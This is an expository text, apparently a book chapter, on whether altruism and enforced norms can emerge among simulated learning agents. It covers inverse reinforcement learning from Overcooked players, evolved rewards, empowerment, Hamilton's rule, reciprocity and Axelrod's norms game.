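Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, wanted human values to enter the simulation. The University of Washington team recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as much onion soup as possible. A second cook had to walk further for onions and kept asking for help. The player could leave an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this left less time to make soup. Players did not know that the second cook was a computer program.

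In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants gave 0.14. The difference was statistically reliable, but it was less than half the standard deviation within either group, so the groups overlapped a great deal. After a round in which the program gave them onions, participants shared about twice as many as before, while those who had received none hardly changed how much they shared.

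The researchers then trained one agent on each group's play by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The agent that learned from Latino participants put a higher value on the other cook having an onion. It also favoured sharing more strongly than the other agent, in both the original kitchen and six new layouts.

A further test replaced onions with money. At each step, the agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent, and again the agent trained on Latino players gave more often. But the researchers had told the agents, in effect, that an onion and a unit of money were both "the resource", so the agents did not extend the value to the new case on their own. The team tested only two groups and one kind of altruism, with little at stake.

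Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, told the University of Washington that children's values are more "caught" than "taught", and the agents caught theirs too. Both agents had the same game and learning method and differed only in the people they learned from, and their degree of altruism varied with those people. Researchers could check other systems in a similar way, by changing the human source and leaving the simulated world as it was. If the agents then treat each other differently, that is a sign that content from the human source has entered the simulation. For example, researchers could run the same simulated town with language models trained on different bodies of text.

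### An audit

The table applies the seven channels to six kinds of system. "No" means that no important human influence came through the channel, and "conditions" means that people made choices there but passed on no content. "Yes" means that human content entered, or would enter if someone built the system as proposed. "In part" covers weaker or indirect influence. The reward column includes any other drives or habits of attention that designers built in, and its entry is "yes" wherever people specified the goal, even one unrelated to morality, such as checkmate. Language-model towns, which are simulated settlements of language-model agents, differ too much in their actions and in how researchers select runs for one answer to cover either channel.

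Only the row for Bejjani and colleagues has no "yes", and their agents cannot learn from one another. Every system whose agents learn from one another or acquire norms has a "yes" under reward.

| System | Pretrained weights | Human language | Demonstrations | Reward | Actions | Choice of runs | Observers' words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | Yes | Conditions | No | No |
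| Agents evolved without reward (Bejjani and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Conditions | In part | In part |
| DeepMind's cultural-transmission agents | No | No | In part | Yes | Conditions | In part | In part |
| Norm-learning agents (Vinitsky and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Cannell's proposed worlds | In part | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model towns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies | Yes |

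## Giving agents values of their own and regard for others

Bejjani and colleagues' agents have no human-made reward, but they also learn nothing during their lives. A designer who wants agents that can learn, and perhaps one day learn from each other, has to decide what they will learn to pursue. The designer can write a reward by hand, let the reward function evolve, rely on selection without any reward, or reward something general such as curiosity. These options differ in how much of the agents' eventual values comes from a person. None of them guarantees that an agent will care about others, which depends on whether helping them benefits the agent.

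### Where an agent's values can come from

The most direct way to get moral behaviour is to reward it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote reward functions based on several ethical theories. Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or one of two similar games, and each agent saw only both players' moves from the previous round. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The table shows how four of the reward functions score these outcomes.

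| Agent's reward | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: its own payoff | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian: the sum of both payoffs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality: 1 minus the gap divided by the sum | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness: 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A fifth, "deontological" agent loses 5 points if it defects against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, and scores 0 otherwise.

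In any single round, the utilitarian and kind agents score more by cooperating, whatever their opponent does. A selfish opponent could therefore defect every time, getting 4 points a round while they get 1. The equality agent gets the highest possible score when both players defect, although both would have been better off cooperating. Tennant and colleagues warn that building one moral theory into an agent without considering what other agents do could lead to exploitation or leave the agent defenceless.

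These agents can't show that morality arises on its own, but they are useful for checking a proposed test for moral behaviour. The test should distinguish a kind agent from a selfish one that cooperates out of prudence, and here the experimenter already knows which is which.

### Letting the reward evolve

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was their only feedback. Their solution was to let each agent inherit its own source of reward. It works as follows:

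1. An agent's genes specify two neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a single number, which represents how good the situation is. The action network chooses what to do.
2. The agent acts, senses its new situation and scores it with the evaluation network.
3. If the score has gone up, learning makes the last action more likely in similar situations. If it has gone down, learning makes that action less likely.
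4. Learning changes only the action network. The evaluation network stays the same for life.
5. Agents that do well reproduce. Their offspring inherit the genes, with some mutations, but not what the parents learned.

An agent born with an evaluation network that scores food highly will learn to find food, while one whose network scores predators highly will learn to approach them and will probably leave few descendants. Selection therefore changes what the agents count as good over generations, without anyone specifying it. Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both learning and evolution with populations that had only one of them, and those with both most often survived to the end of the simulation.

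This design gives an agent an inherited standard that guides its learning throughout life, which the grid world's agents lack. But once selection has built the habit of eating into newborns' action networks, agents will eat whether or not their evaluation networks score food highly. Mutations can then erode the value placed on food without affecting behaviour, and an observer who watched only the behaviour would miss this.

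Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put the general idea into mathematics. Let h be the full history of an agent's life and F(h) its fitness, meaning its reproductive success or whatever stands in for it. The best reward function is then

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

where the average covers the lives of agents that learn from r, in all the environments they might face. The best reward need not resemble fitness. In a world with long winters, agents that enjoyed having a full store might outlive agents that enjoyed only eating, even though a full store feeds nobody until winter.

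The same work helps explain what "for its own sake" means in the definition of a value. Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, which evolution has built in, from secondary rewards, which an animal comes to like because they predict primary ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself because explorers left more descendants. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so, which is evidence against a once influential theory that all motivation comes from needs such as hunger and thirst. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploration also keeps its appeal, whereas a secondary reward loses its appeal unless the animal keeps finding it paired with a primary one. An animal can therefore pursue something for its own sake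 even though the desire evolved because it was useful, and the same could be true of concern for others.

In this framework, a person still has to write F. In a sealed world, actual births and deaths could replace F, as they did in Ackley and Littman's work.

### Selection without rewards, and the size of the world

Bejjani and colleagues used no rewards. They varied the world from 64 by 64 squares with 128 founders to 1,024 by 1,024 squares with 32,768 founders, and ran each combination four times on the beach map. They counted inland foraging as having evolved if the uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak.

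| World size | With compass: foraging evolved | With compass: died out | Without compass: foraging evolved | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

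Because there were only four runs per condition, the team added 192 more in two of the world sizes. Populations in the 128-square world died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the 512-square world, and inland foraging evolved about six times faster in the larger world. Bejjani and colleagues suggest this is because a large population is less likely to fall to zero by chance and produces more mutations for selection to work on. Walsman told John that a larger population is "less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on".

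Population size matters for morality because a tendency to help others may put the first agents that have it at a disadvantage and only later benefit their descendants. A small population might die out before the tendency became common. But a larger population cannot make up for the agents' lack of memory and learning.

### Curiosity and empowerment

The remaining option is to reward something so general that it has no moral content, such as curiosity. But an agent rewarded for failed predictions may keep watching anything random, because random events never become predictable.

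Another is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Roughly, it measures how many different futures an agent can bring about. If A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards, then

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

Here p(a) is how often the agent tries each action, and p(s′|a) is how likely each result is after that action. The sum runs over all actions and results. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between action and result, which is the number of bits of information the action provides about the result. The maximum means that the agent is scored on the best way it could vary its actions, even if it doesn't vary them that way.

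When each action has one certain result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable results. An agent in the open that can stay put or move in four directions has five possible results, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner it has three, or about 1.58 bits. A dead agent has only one possible result, so its empowerment is zero. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive and out of corners, even if its designers specified neither goal.

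Seeking empowerment for oneself isn't regard for others, because an agent that seeks only its own may treat a neighbour as an obstacle or a tool. Under the formula, a neighbour in an adjacent square cuts the agent's five possible results to four, which lowers its empowerment to 2 bits, and killing the neighbour restores the missing 0.32. Cannell's plan for altruistic agents also uses empowerment, but has them seek it for others.

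The evolved reward looks like the best of these options for a sealed world. It gives agents something to pursue, lets them learn, and doesn't require a person to decide what they should want. It could include curiosity, if curious agents survived better. Whether it would include the welfare of others depends on when helping them leaves an agent with more descendants.

### Hamilton's rule

In a hypothetical population, agents meet in pairs, and a fraction p of them carry a gene that makes them help their partner. Helping leaves the helper with c fewer offspring and gives the partner b more.

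If the agents paired up at random, everyone would have the same chance, p, of getting a helper as a partner. Relatives change this because they tend to carry the same genes. Let r be the chance that two partners share the gene through a common ancestor. A helper's partner is then a helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a non-helper's partner is a helper with probability only (1 − r)p. Compared with an agent that neither gives nor receives help, each type gains on average:

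helper: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

non-helper: b(1 − r)p

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rb − c. The gene spreads when this is positive, that is, when

rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. The rule doesn't contain the fraction p, so in this simple model it holds whether helpers are rare or common.

If the helper loses 1 offspring and the recipient gains 3, a gene for helping spreads when the recipient is a full sibling with the same two parents (r = 1/2, rb = 1.5) but not when it is a cousin (r = 1/8, rb = 0.375). In the grid world, every agent has one parent and differs from it only by mutation, so r between close relatives could be near 1. Helping them would then spread whenever the recipient gained more offspring than the helper lost.

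That world has some of what kin recognition needs. A newborn appears directly behind its parent, out of reach of the parent's attack, and inherits a slightly altered copy of the parent's colour. Agents with vision can see colour, so an observer could check whether they spare neighbours who look like them. But relatives who stay close together also compete for the same food, and a sibling that survives may eat what another needed, which reduces the real value of b to the family.

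*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule with simulated robots that foraged in groups of eight. A robot that brought in food could keep the benefit or share it with the others. The researchers varied the cost (c), the benefit (b) and the relatedness within groups, and let the robots' neural networks evolve for hundreds of generations. Sharing evolved when relatedness was higher than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The result is impressive because the formula ignores how a neural network controls a robot. But the experimenters set the relatedness within each group and the robots didn't choose whom to share with, so they could evolve to share without recognising kin or noticing whether anyone was hungry.

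*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents that learned to recognise their kin. Their reward reflected the success of their genes, including after their deaths. Early on, they mostly met unrelated founders and learned that attacking was always worthwhile. They also attacked their own families, but this violence fell quickly once they began to recognise them. Old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger ones eat them. The population grew, though agents lived shorter lives.

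The old agents discovered this self-sacrifice for the young without being told to do it, and an observer might call it devotion. But their underlying concern for descendants was built in, because their designers had written the success of each agent's genes into its reward. An agent with an evolved evaluation network would be more interesting, because selection would have to produce that concern as well.

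### Reciprocity

Hamilton's rule cannot explain help between strangers unless something else brings helpers together. Another possible explanation is that the stranger may return the favour. Suppose that after each meeting, two agents have a probability w of meeting again. At each meeting, an agent can help its partner by giving up c so that the partner gains b. Suppose also that the partner plays tit for tat, which means it helps at first and afterwards copies whatever the other agent did last time. We can then compare two ways of treating this partner.

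An agent that always helps this partner gains b − c at every meeting. The expected number of meetings is 1 + w + w² + …, which equals 1/(1 − w), so the total gain is (b − c)/(1 − w). An agent that never helps gains b at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Helping is the better choice when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

which simplifies to

w > c/b

With c = 1 and b = 3, helping earns more than refusing only if the agents' chance of meeting again, w, is greater than one in three. If w is 0.5, helping earns 2/0.5 = 4 in total and refusing earns 3. If w is 0.2, helping earns 2/0.8 = 2.5 and refusing still earns 3.

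Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, which makes the condition for reciprocity stricter. If each future meeting is worth only γ times as much as the one before, the condition becomes γw > c/b. An agent with γ = 0.6 and w = 0.5 has a product of 0.3, just below one third, and will learn to refuse. A designer can therefore rule out reciprocity unintentionally through the choice of γ alone.

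Reciprocity is also hard to start. A lone tit-for-tat player among agents that never help loses c at its first meeting with each of them and gets nothing back. Robert Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out in 1981 that clusters of reciprocators can overcome this because they meet each other often enough.

### Choosing partners and competing groups

In the derivation of Hamilton's rule, kinship matters only because it makes helpers meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. Anything else that brings helpers together has a similar effect. If agents can see who is generous and choose to work with them, r measures how successfully they do so.

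Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used partner sorting and an evolved reward. Five agents at a time played one of two games for 1,000 steps, and each apple collected earned 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples are still nearby, so picking too many can leave a patch permanently bare. Agents could also fine each other.

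Each agent's total reward was its own score plus a bonus or penalty from a small "reward network". The network's input was each of the five players' recent rewards, with older rewards gradually counting for less. Its weights evolved, so selection could make an agent enjoy other players' success, resent it or ignore it. The agents then learned to play by reinforcement learning.

Without reward networks, the groups scored a total of about 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, the total agents get by grabbing apples as fast as they can. When players met at random, giving each agent its own reward network did not help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Selection tended to make these networks selfish. When the program instead grouped cooperative agents together, the groups with individual reward networks scored very highly. Sorting the agents without giving them reward networks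 made no difference, so they needed both a motive to cooperate and suitable partners.

The program matched agents according to how many steps each had spent cleaning, and the agents did not choose their partners. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a method inspired by competition between groups.

A small example shows how such competition can favour helpers. One group of ten has eight helpers, and another group of ten has two. Without any help, each member would have 10 offspring. Each helper has 1 fewer offspring as a result of helping, but adds 0.5 offspring to every member of its group, including itself.

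| | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Share of helpers before | Share of helpers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 8 helpers | 13 | 14 | 80% | 78.8% |
| Group with 2 helpers | 10 | 11 | 20% | 18.5% |
| Both groups together | | | 50% | 51.7% |

Helpers do worse than non-helpers in both groups, yet their share of the whole population rises because the group with more helpers grows faster. The advantage doesn't last if the groups stay as they are, since non-helpers become a larger share of each one. For it to last, groups have to split or re-form often enough for helpers to end up together again.

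In the second method of Wang and colleagues, all five players in a game received the same reward network. The networks that controlled each player's actions competed on individual scores, while the reward networks competed on the five players' total score. Groups of randomly chosen players now did as well as the sorted groups, and as well as earlier agents whose designers had built in a dislike of inequality. The evolved reward networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was apparently enough for an agent to find other players' rewards rewarding, while preventing overpicking in Harvest seemed to require something more complicated.

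Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to regard for others as a value. An agent with the Cleanup network benefits, by its own standard, when another agent eats an apple, and it will give up apples to make that happen. But Wang and colleagues evolved the rewards by selecting for the group's total score, which is also what the utilitarian agent of Tennant and colleagues maximises. Nobody wrote "care about others" into the agents' reward, but the standard for choosing rewards came close to it. A sealed world would need groups that actually grow, split and die out, without a program adding up their scores.

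The agents also knew exactly how much reward every other agent was getting. Animals have to work this out from signals, which can change once rivals start to benefit from them. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) evolved robots that competed for food and emitted light. Successful robots gathered around the food, so their light revealed where it was. Over the generations, the robots evolved to give away less of this information, but they never hid it completely, because they gained less from hiding it as the light became less informative. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping a population will develop a shared moral language, because conflict can weaken the communication such a language requires.

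### Where regard stops

Agents may help each other only for what they get back. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents to take into account that their opponents were learning too. Against simpler learners, these agents learned extortion, steering the other player into cooperating while giving less in return. Agents that also had to deal with others like themselves came to cooperate. Their concern for others was the same in both cases, but they cooperated only with opponents that could influence them back.

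Reciprocity has the same limit. If a partner is about to leave for good, w is 0, and if a partner is too weak to return a favour, b is 0. In either case, the helper gains nothing by helping. Hamilton's rule leaves out anyone who doesn't share the gene, partner choice leaves out those whose opinion doesn't matter, and competition between groups can reward hostility to outsiders. David Hume imagined creatures so weak that they could never make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not strictly apply to them. A population that had evolved to cooperate only for mutual advantage would have no motive to treat such creatures gently.

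Designers can build in a motive that goes further. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, gave a simulated robot a crude form of empathy. The robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random, and whichever of them is badly placed in a collision gets hurt. The robot earns 1 point for every step it keeps working. To judge a situation, it first estimates the value of its own position. It then imagines that it and the cat have swapped places, and estimates the value of that position by its own standards. Finally it combines the two:

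β × own value + (1 − β) × value in the other's place

The designers set β, the robot's selfishness, between 0 and 1. More selfish robots hurt the cat more often. This made survival easier, because an injured cat left the room and took the only source of danger with it. Less selfish robots learned more slowly, but eventually managed to survive without hurting the cat.

If these robots had been competing to reproduce, the selfish ones would presumably have had the advantage, at least until the others caught up. Selection would then push β towards 1 unless harming the cat later put the robot at a disadvantage. This kind of empathy also depends on the other agent being similar to the robot. It works for a collision, which is bad for both, but a robot that valued a charged battery would give no weight to the cat's need for sleep.

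Evolved concern might nevertheless extend to cases where it brings no advantage, because evolution works through motives, and motives are often imprecise. A reed warbler feeds whatever chick is begging in its nest, even a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own young out. This behaviour evolved because the chicks in the nest were usually the warbler's own. The reward networks of Wang and colleagues were similarly imprecise. They received the other players' rewards but no information about who could repay a favour, so they could not limit concern to players who could.

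Selection would tend to correct such a mistake if it substantially reduced the agents' fitness and they could tell useful neighbours from useless ones. A designer who wanted agents to care about the helpless might therefore do better to give them senses too coarse to make that distinction, although they would also be easier to cheat.

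## How shared rules form and are enforced

Agents that help their kin or return favours may do so without following any rule. A rule exists only if others notice when an agent breaks it and punish that agent. Female fruit flies that watch another female mate later prefer males that look like the one she chose, and *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* reports that such preferences can spread and become local traditions. These traditions are culture because the flies learn them from each other. They would start to become norms if flies harassed any neighbour that chose a male of the wrong colour.

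Harassing a neighbour to enforce a rule takes time and risks injury, while the whole group shares any benefit. Each agent is therefore better off leaving the punishing to others, but if they all do so, nobody punishes. This is called a second-order dilemma because it comes from using punishment to solve the first one. A theory of norms has to explain who spends the time and takes the risk to enforce them.

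### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simulation in which the willingness to punish could evolve. Its 20 agents inherit two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each of which takes one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The game works as follows:

1. An agent gets a chance to defect. It knows S, the probability that any given agent will see the defection, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1 each time.
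2. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than S.
3. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.
4. A round ends when every agent has had one chance to defect, and a generation ends after four rounds. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one below leave none, and the rest leave one. Offspring inherit both traits, with occasional mutations.

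| Event | Effect on the agent that acts | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| Punishing a defector | −2 | −9 for the defector |

This is a social dilemma because one defection gains an agent 3 points, but if everyone defects once and nobody punishes, each agent ends up with 3 − 19 = −16 points.

Whether defecting pays depends on S and on V, the average vengefulness of the others. A defector can expect 19 × S × V punishments, which cost it 171SV points, so its own score rises if SV is below 3/171. But selection compares agents with each other. A defection also takes 1 point from each of the others and makes each of them spend 2SV points on punishing, on average. The defector therefore gets ahead of them when

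4 > 169SV

If everyone is fully vengeful (V = 1), an agent gains by defecting only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. If V is 0.1, the threshold rises to about 24%. If V is below about 0.024, an agent always gains by defecting.

A vengeful population deters nearly all defection, but vengefulness doesn't last. Suppose an agent's 19 neighbours all defect in one round, and the agent has a one-half chance of seeing each defection. If it is fully vengeful, it punishes 9.5 of them on average and loses 19 points doing so. Each neighbour loses an average of 4.5 points from this punishment, so punishing puts the agent 14.5 points behind them. If only one neighbour defects, an agent that punishes it comes out ahead of the defector but 2 points behind the agents that did nothing. Less vengeful agents therefore leave more offspring, punishment becomes rarer, and bolder agents start to do better.

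Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but concluded that the norm should usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and confirmed that the norm usually collapses, using 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. They also proved that if the traits can take any value between 0 and 1, the only stable population is one in which everyone is completely bold and nobody punishes. The same problem arises outside this game. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishers provide a public good, so agents that cooperate but never punish can exploit them. Punishing may spread at first if punishers gain more from it than they lose, but it cannot become more than moderately common.

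### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a rule about enforcing other rules. In the second version of his game, agents can also punish an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it. Each of the 18 remaining agents has the same chance, S, of noticing this failure to punish. An agent that notices punishes the bystander with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. As before, the punisher loses 2 points and the target loses 9.

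A witness now has more reason to punish a defector. It loses 2 points by punishing, but an average of 18 × 9 × S × V = 162SV points by letting the defection pass. If S and V are both one half, the second loss is 40.5 points. Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations. The norm held in all five, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

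Galan and Izquierdo ran this version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm had nearly always become established by generation 100, as in Axelrod's runs, but it usually collapsed in the long run. They then changed other features of the model.

| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, up to a million generations | Usually held at generation 100, usually collapsed later |
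| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | Collapsed much sooner and tended to stay collapsed |
| Milder punishment of bystanders, costing them 0.9 and the punisher 0.2 | Collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | Collapsed quickly, with a long-run probability close to 1 |
| Reward for defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost all runs |

The norm collapses because it deters all but the defections least likely to be seen. In a fully vengeful population, an agent gains from defecting only when S is below 2.4%. At such low values of S, a bystander who ignores a defection is also unlikely to be noticed. Punishing is the better choice only if 162SV is more than 2, which for V = 1 means that S is above 1/81, or about 1.2%. A witness therefore does better to ignore roughly half of the defections that still tempt agents. Forgiving agents gain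 a small advantage, average vengefulness falls, and bystanders become even less likely to be punished for ignoring defections.

Chance can have the same effect. While nobody defects, vengeful and forgiving agents score the same, so selection cannot maintain vengefulness, and it may drift downwards. By the time a bold mutant appears, too few punishers may be left to stop it. Lowering the mutation rate made the collapse come sooner because it allowed longer periods without defection.

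The arithmetic also explains two of the other results. With the milder penalty, a bystander who doesn't punish risks losing only 16.2SV points. Even if V is 1, punishing loses fewer points only when S is above about 12%, and a vengeful population already deters defection at those values of S. Galan and Izquierdo consider the milder penalty more realistic, since people may complain about someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom about a colleague who fails to complain. Raising the reward for defecting to 10 increases the threshold for defection from 4/169 to 11/169. Agents then defect when others are more likely to be watching, so bystanders who don't punish still risk being punished themselves. A norm people are often tempted to break may therefore be easier to maintain than one they hardly ever break.

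Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results. Axelrod, like Galan and Izquierdo, suspected that a metanorm works only if the same trait controls how readily agents punish defectors and how readily they punish bystanders, but this replication cast doubt on that. The replications therefore leave open whether metanorms can sustain a norm, but they show how much depends on settings that Axelrod had no particular reason to choose. Galan and Izquierdo do not blame him, because nobody in 1986 had the computing power to run the model for so long. Someone who sees a norm in a simulated world today can at least run the simulation for much longer and change the arbitrary settings.

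Enforcement may be less fragile when groups compete. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) point out that an agent loses something every time it helps, however many others also help, but loses something by punishing only when somebody breaks the rule. Where nearly everyone complies, punishers are barely worse off than their neighbours, so a modest advantage for orderly groups over disorderly ones may be enough to keep punishers in the population.

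### Cooperation "or anything else"

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) presents a model in which punishment can keep a rule stable regardless of what the rule requires. Boyd and Richerson's examples, as quoted in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), are "wearing a tie, being kind to animals, or eating the brains of dead relatives". The model includes "moralistic" agents, which follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it and punish anyone who fails to punish. They can keep the rule stable if being punished is worse for a rule-breaker than complying, and if moralistic agents are already common. A lone moralistic agent would have to punish everybody, to its own detriment.

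A small change to Axelrod's game shows the same thing. Selection in the game depends only on the differences between agents' scores. Before any punishment, a defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead of each of them. If defecting instead gave the defector 5 points and every other agent 1, the difference would still be 4. With the same random numbers, the program would therefore produce exactly the same history, with the same agents defecting, punishing and reproducing in every generation. But the norm would now suppress an act that raises the group's total score by 24 points, instead of one that lowers it by 16.

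Enforcement can explain why a group has stable rules, but not why the rules are good. If simulated agents punish theft, that is evidence of a norm, but they might have punished generosity just as reliably. Competition between groups could favour better rules, but that is a different process and needs its own evidence.

Enforcement can also serve only the enforcer. For example, the agents that Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025, which were not built on language models, extorted cooperation from simpler opponents. This was pressure between two players, not a norm, because no third party was involved.

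### A pointless taboo

Axelrod's agents inherit their vengefulness, but people seem to learn much of how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that metanorms differ substantially between societies, which suggests that newcomers can learn them. Axelrod's model also leaves out a problem for agents that learn by reinforcement, which is that punishing takes several steps. Such an agent has to recognise an offender, get close, turn towards it and fire.

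Köster and colleagues studied how agents learn to do this in their world of poisonous berries, where the poison takes effect only after 100 steps. They trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played together in each episode of 1,000 steps. The agents began with random weights and saw only the coloured squares around them. There were three conditions:

- **No rules.** No berry is taboo.
- **Important rule.** The poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others but cannot see its own mark.
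- **Silly rule.** The poisonous berry is taboo, and so is a harmless one.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because they had eaten many other berries by the time the poison took effect and couldn't tell which one was to blame. With the important rule, punishment usually came much sooner than the poison's effects, and the agents learned to leave the berry alone. After the early stages of training, the group's total reward was higher than without rules, even though each punishment took 20 points from the group (the punisher gained 15 and the target lost 35).

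For part of the training, groups with both the important taboo and the harmless one earned the most, even though agents lose food by obeying the harmless taboo and points by enforcing it. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a statistically reliable advantage over the important taboo alone in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained reliable after a correction for making ten comparisons.

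The order in which agents learned explains this. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, because those shots only lost them points. Then they got better at hitting marked ones. They learned to avoid the taboo berries only once punishment had become reliable. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, so all agents get more practice at punishing. That practice carries over because chasing a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, whereas agents have to learn compliance separately for each berry.

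Differences between populations fit this explanation better in one condition than in the other. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could easily have been due to chance.

Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually, putting each one in an otherwise empty room with a single object for 30 steps, with its learning switched off. Agents trained with both taboos avoided the poisonous berry more than those trained with one, and punished a marked agent more readily. They also avoided the harmless taboo berry, although eating it would have earned 4 points and nobody was there to punish them. They had learned to avoid this berry because eating it used to bring punishment, and nothing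 suggests that they took the empty room into account, so the result is not good evidence that they would knowingly give up points to keep a rule. If learning had been switched back on, they would probably have rediscovered in time that the berry was good to eat.

The designers supplied most of this norm, including the list of forbidden berries, the marks on offenders, the beam, and a net reward of 15 points for using it on a marked agent. The reward removed the second-order dilemma, since agents gained by punishing offenders. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement with medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could declare acts unlawful but ordinary citizens did all the enforcing. In the simulation, the program set the rules, and the agents learned to enforce and obey them.

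The reward for punishing may also explain why enforcement came before compliance. Heyes suggests the reverse order for children, who first get used to what people around them do and then react badly to anything unfamiliar. In her view, the motive to punish develops from compliance. Köster and colleagues' agents had that motive from the start, so their experiment cannot show which would come first in a population that had to develop it.

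### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky and colleagues let their agents zap each other too, but did not specify which acts were forbidden. An agent's colour changes with its recent behaviour, so others can judge it without having seen the act. Unlike the mark in the berry experiment, the colour does not indicate whether the act was wrong.

Whenever agent i is close enough to zap agent j, the program makes a record with four parts:

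(i, j, c, z)

Here c is what i could see at that moment, and z is 1 if i zapped j and 0 if it did not. Every agent immediately receives all of these records. Wang and colleagues' agents had more information, since they could see exactly how much reward every other agent was getting. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents are in a similar position to drivers, who can't observe one another's satisfaction but can hear who honks at whom.

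Each agent uses the records to train a classifier, a part of its network that predicts from another agent's situation whether the group would zap that agent. The agent doing the zapping then receives a reward if its classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty if it does not.

A shared rule can start by accident. At first, agents zap each other roughly at random. Suppose that, by chance, those planting red berries get zapped slightly more often than the rest. The classifiers learn this pattern, and agents are then rewarded for zapping red planters. The next records are more one-sided, so the classifiers become more confident. Before long, red planters are zapped so often that agents switch to another colour. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It helps groups get enough participants to start a collective project and stop others from living off their work.

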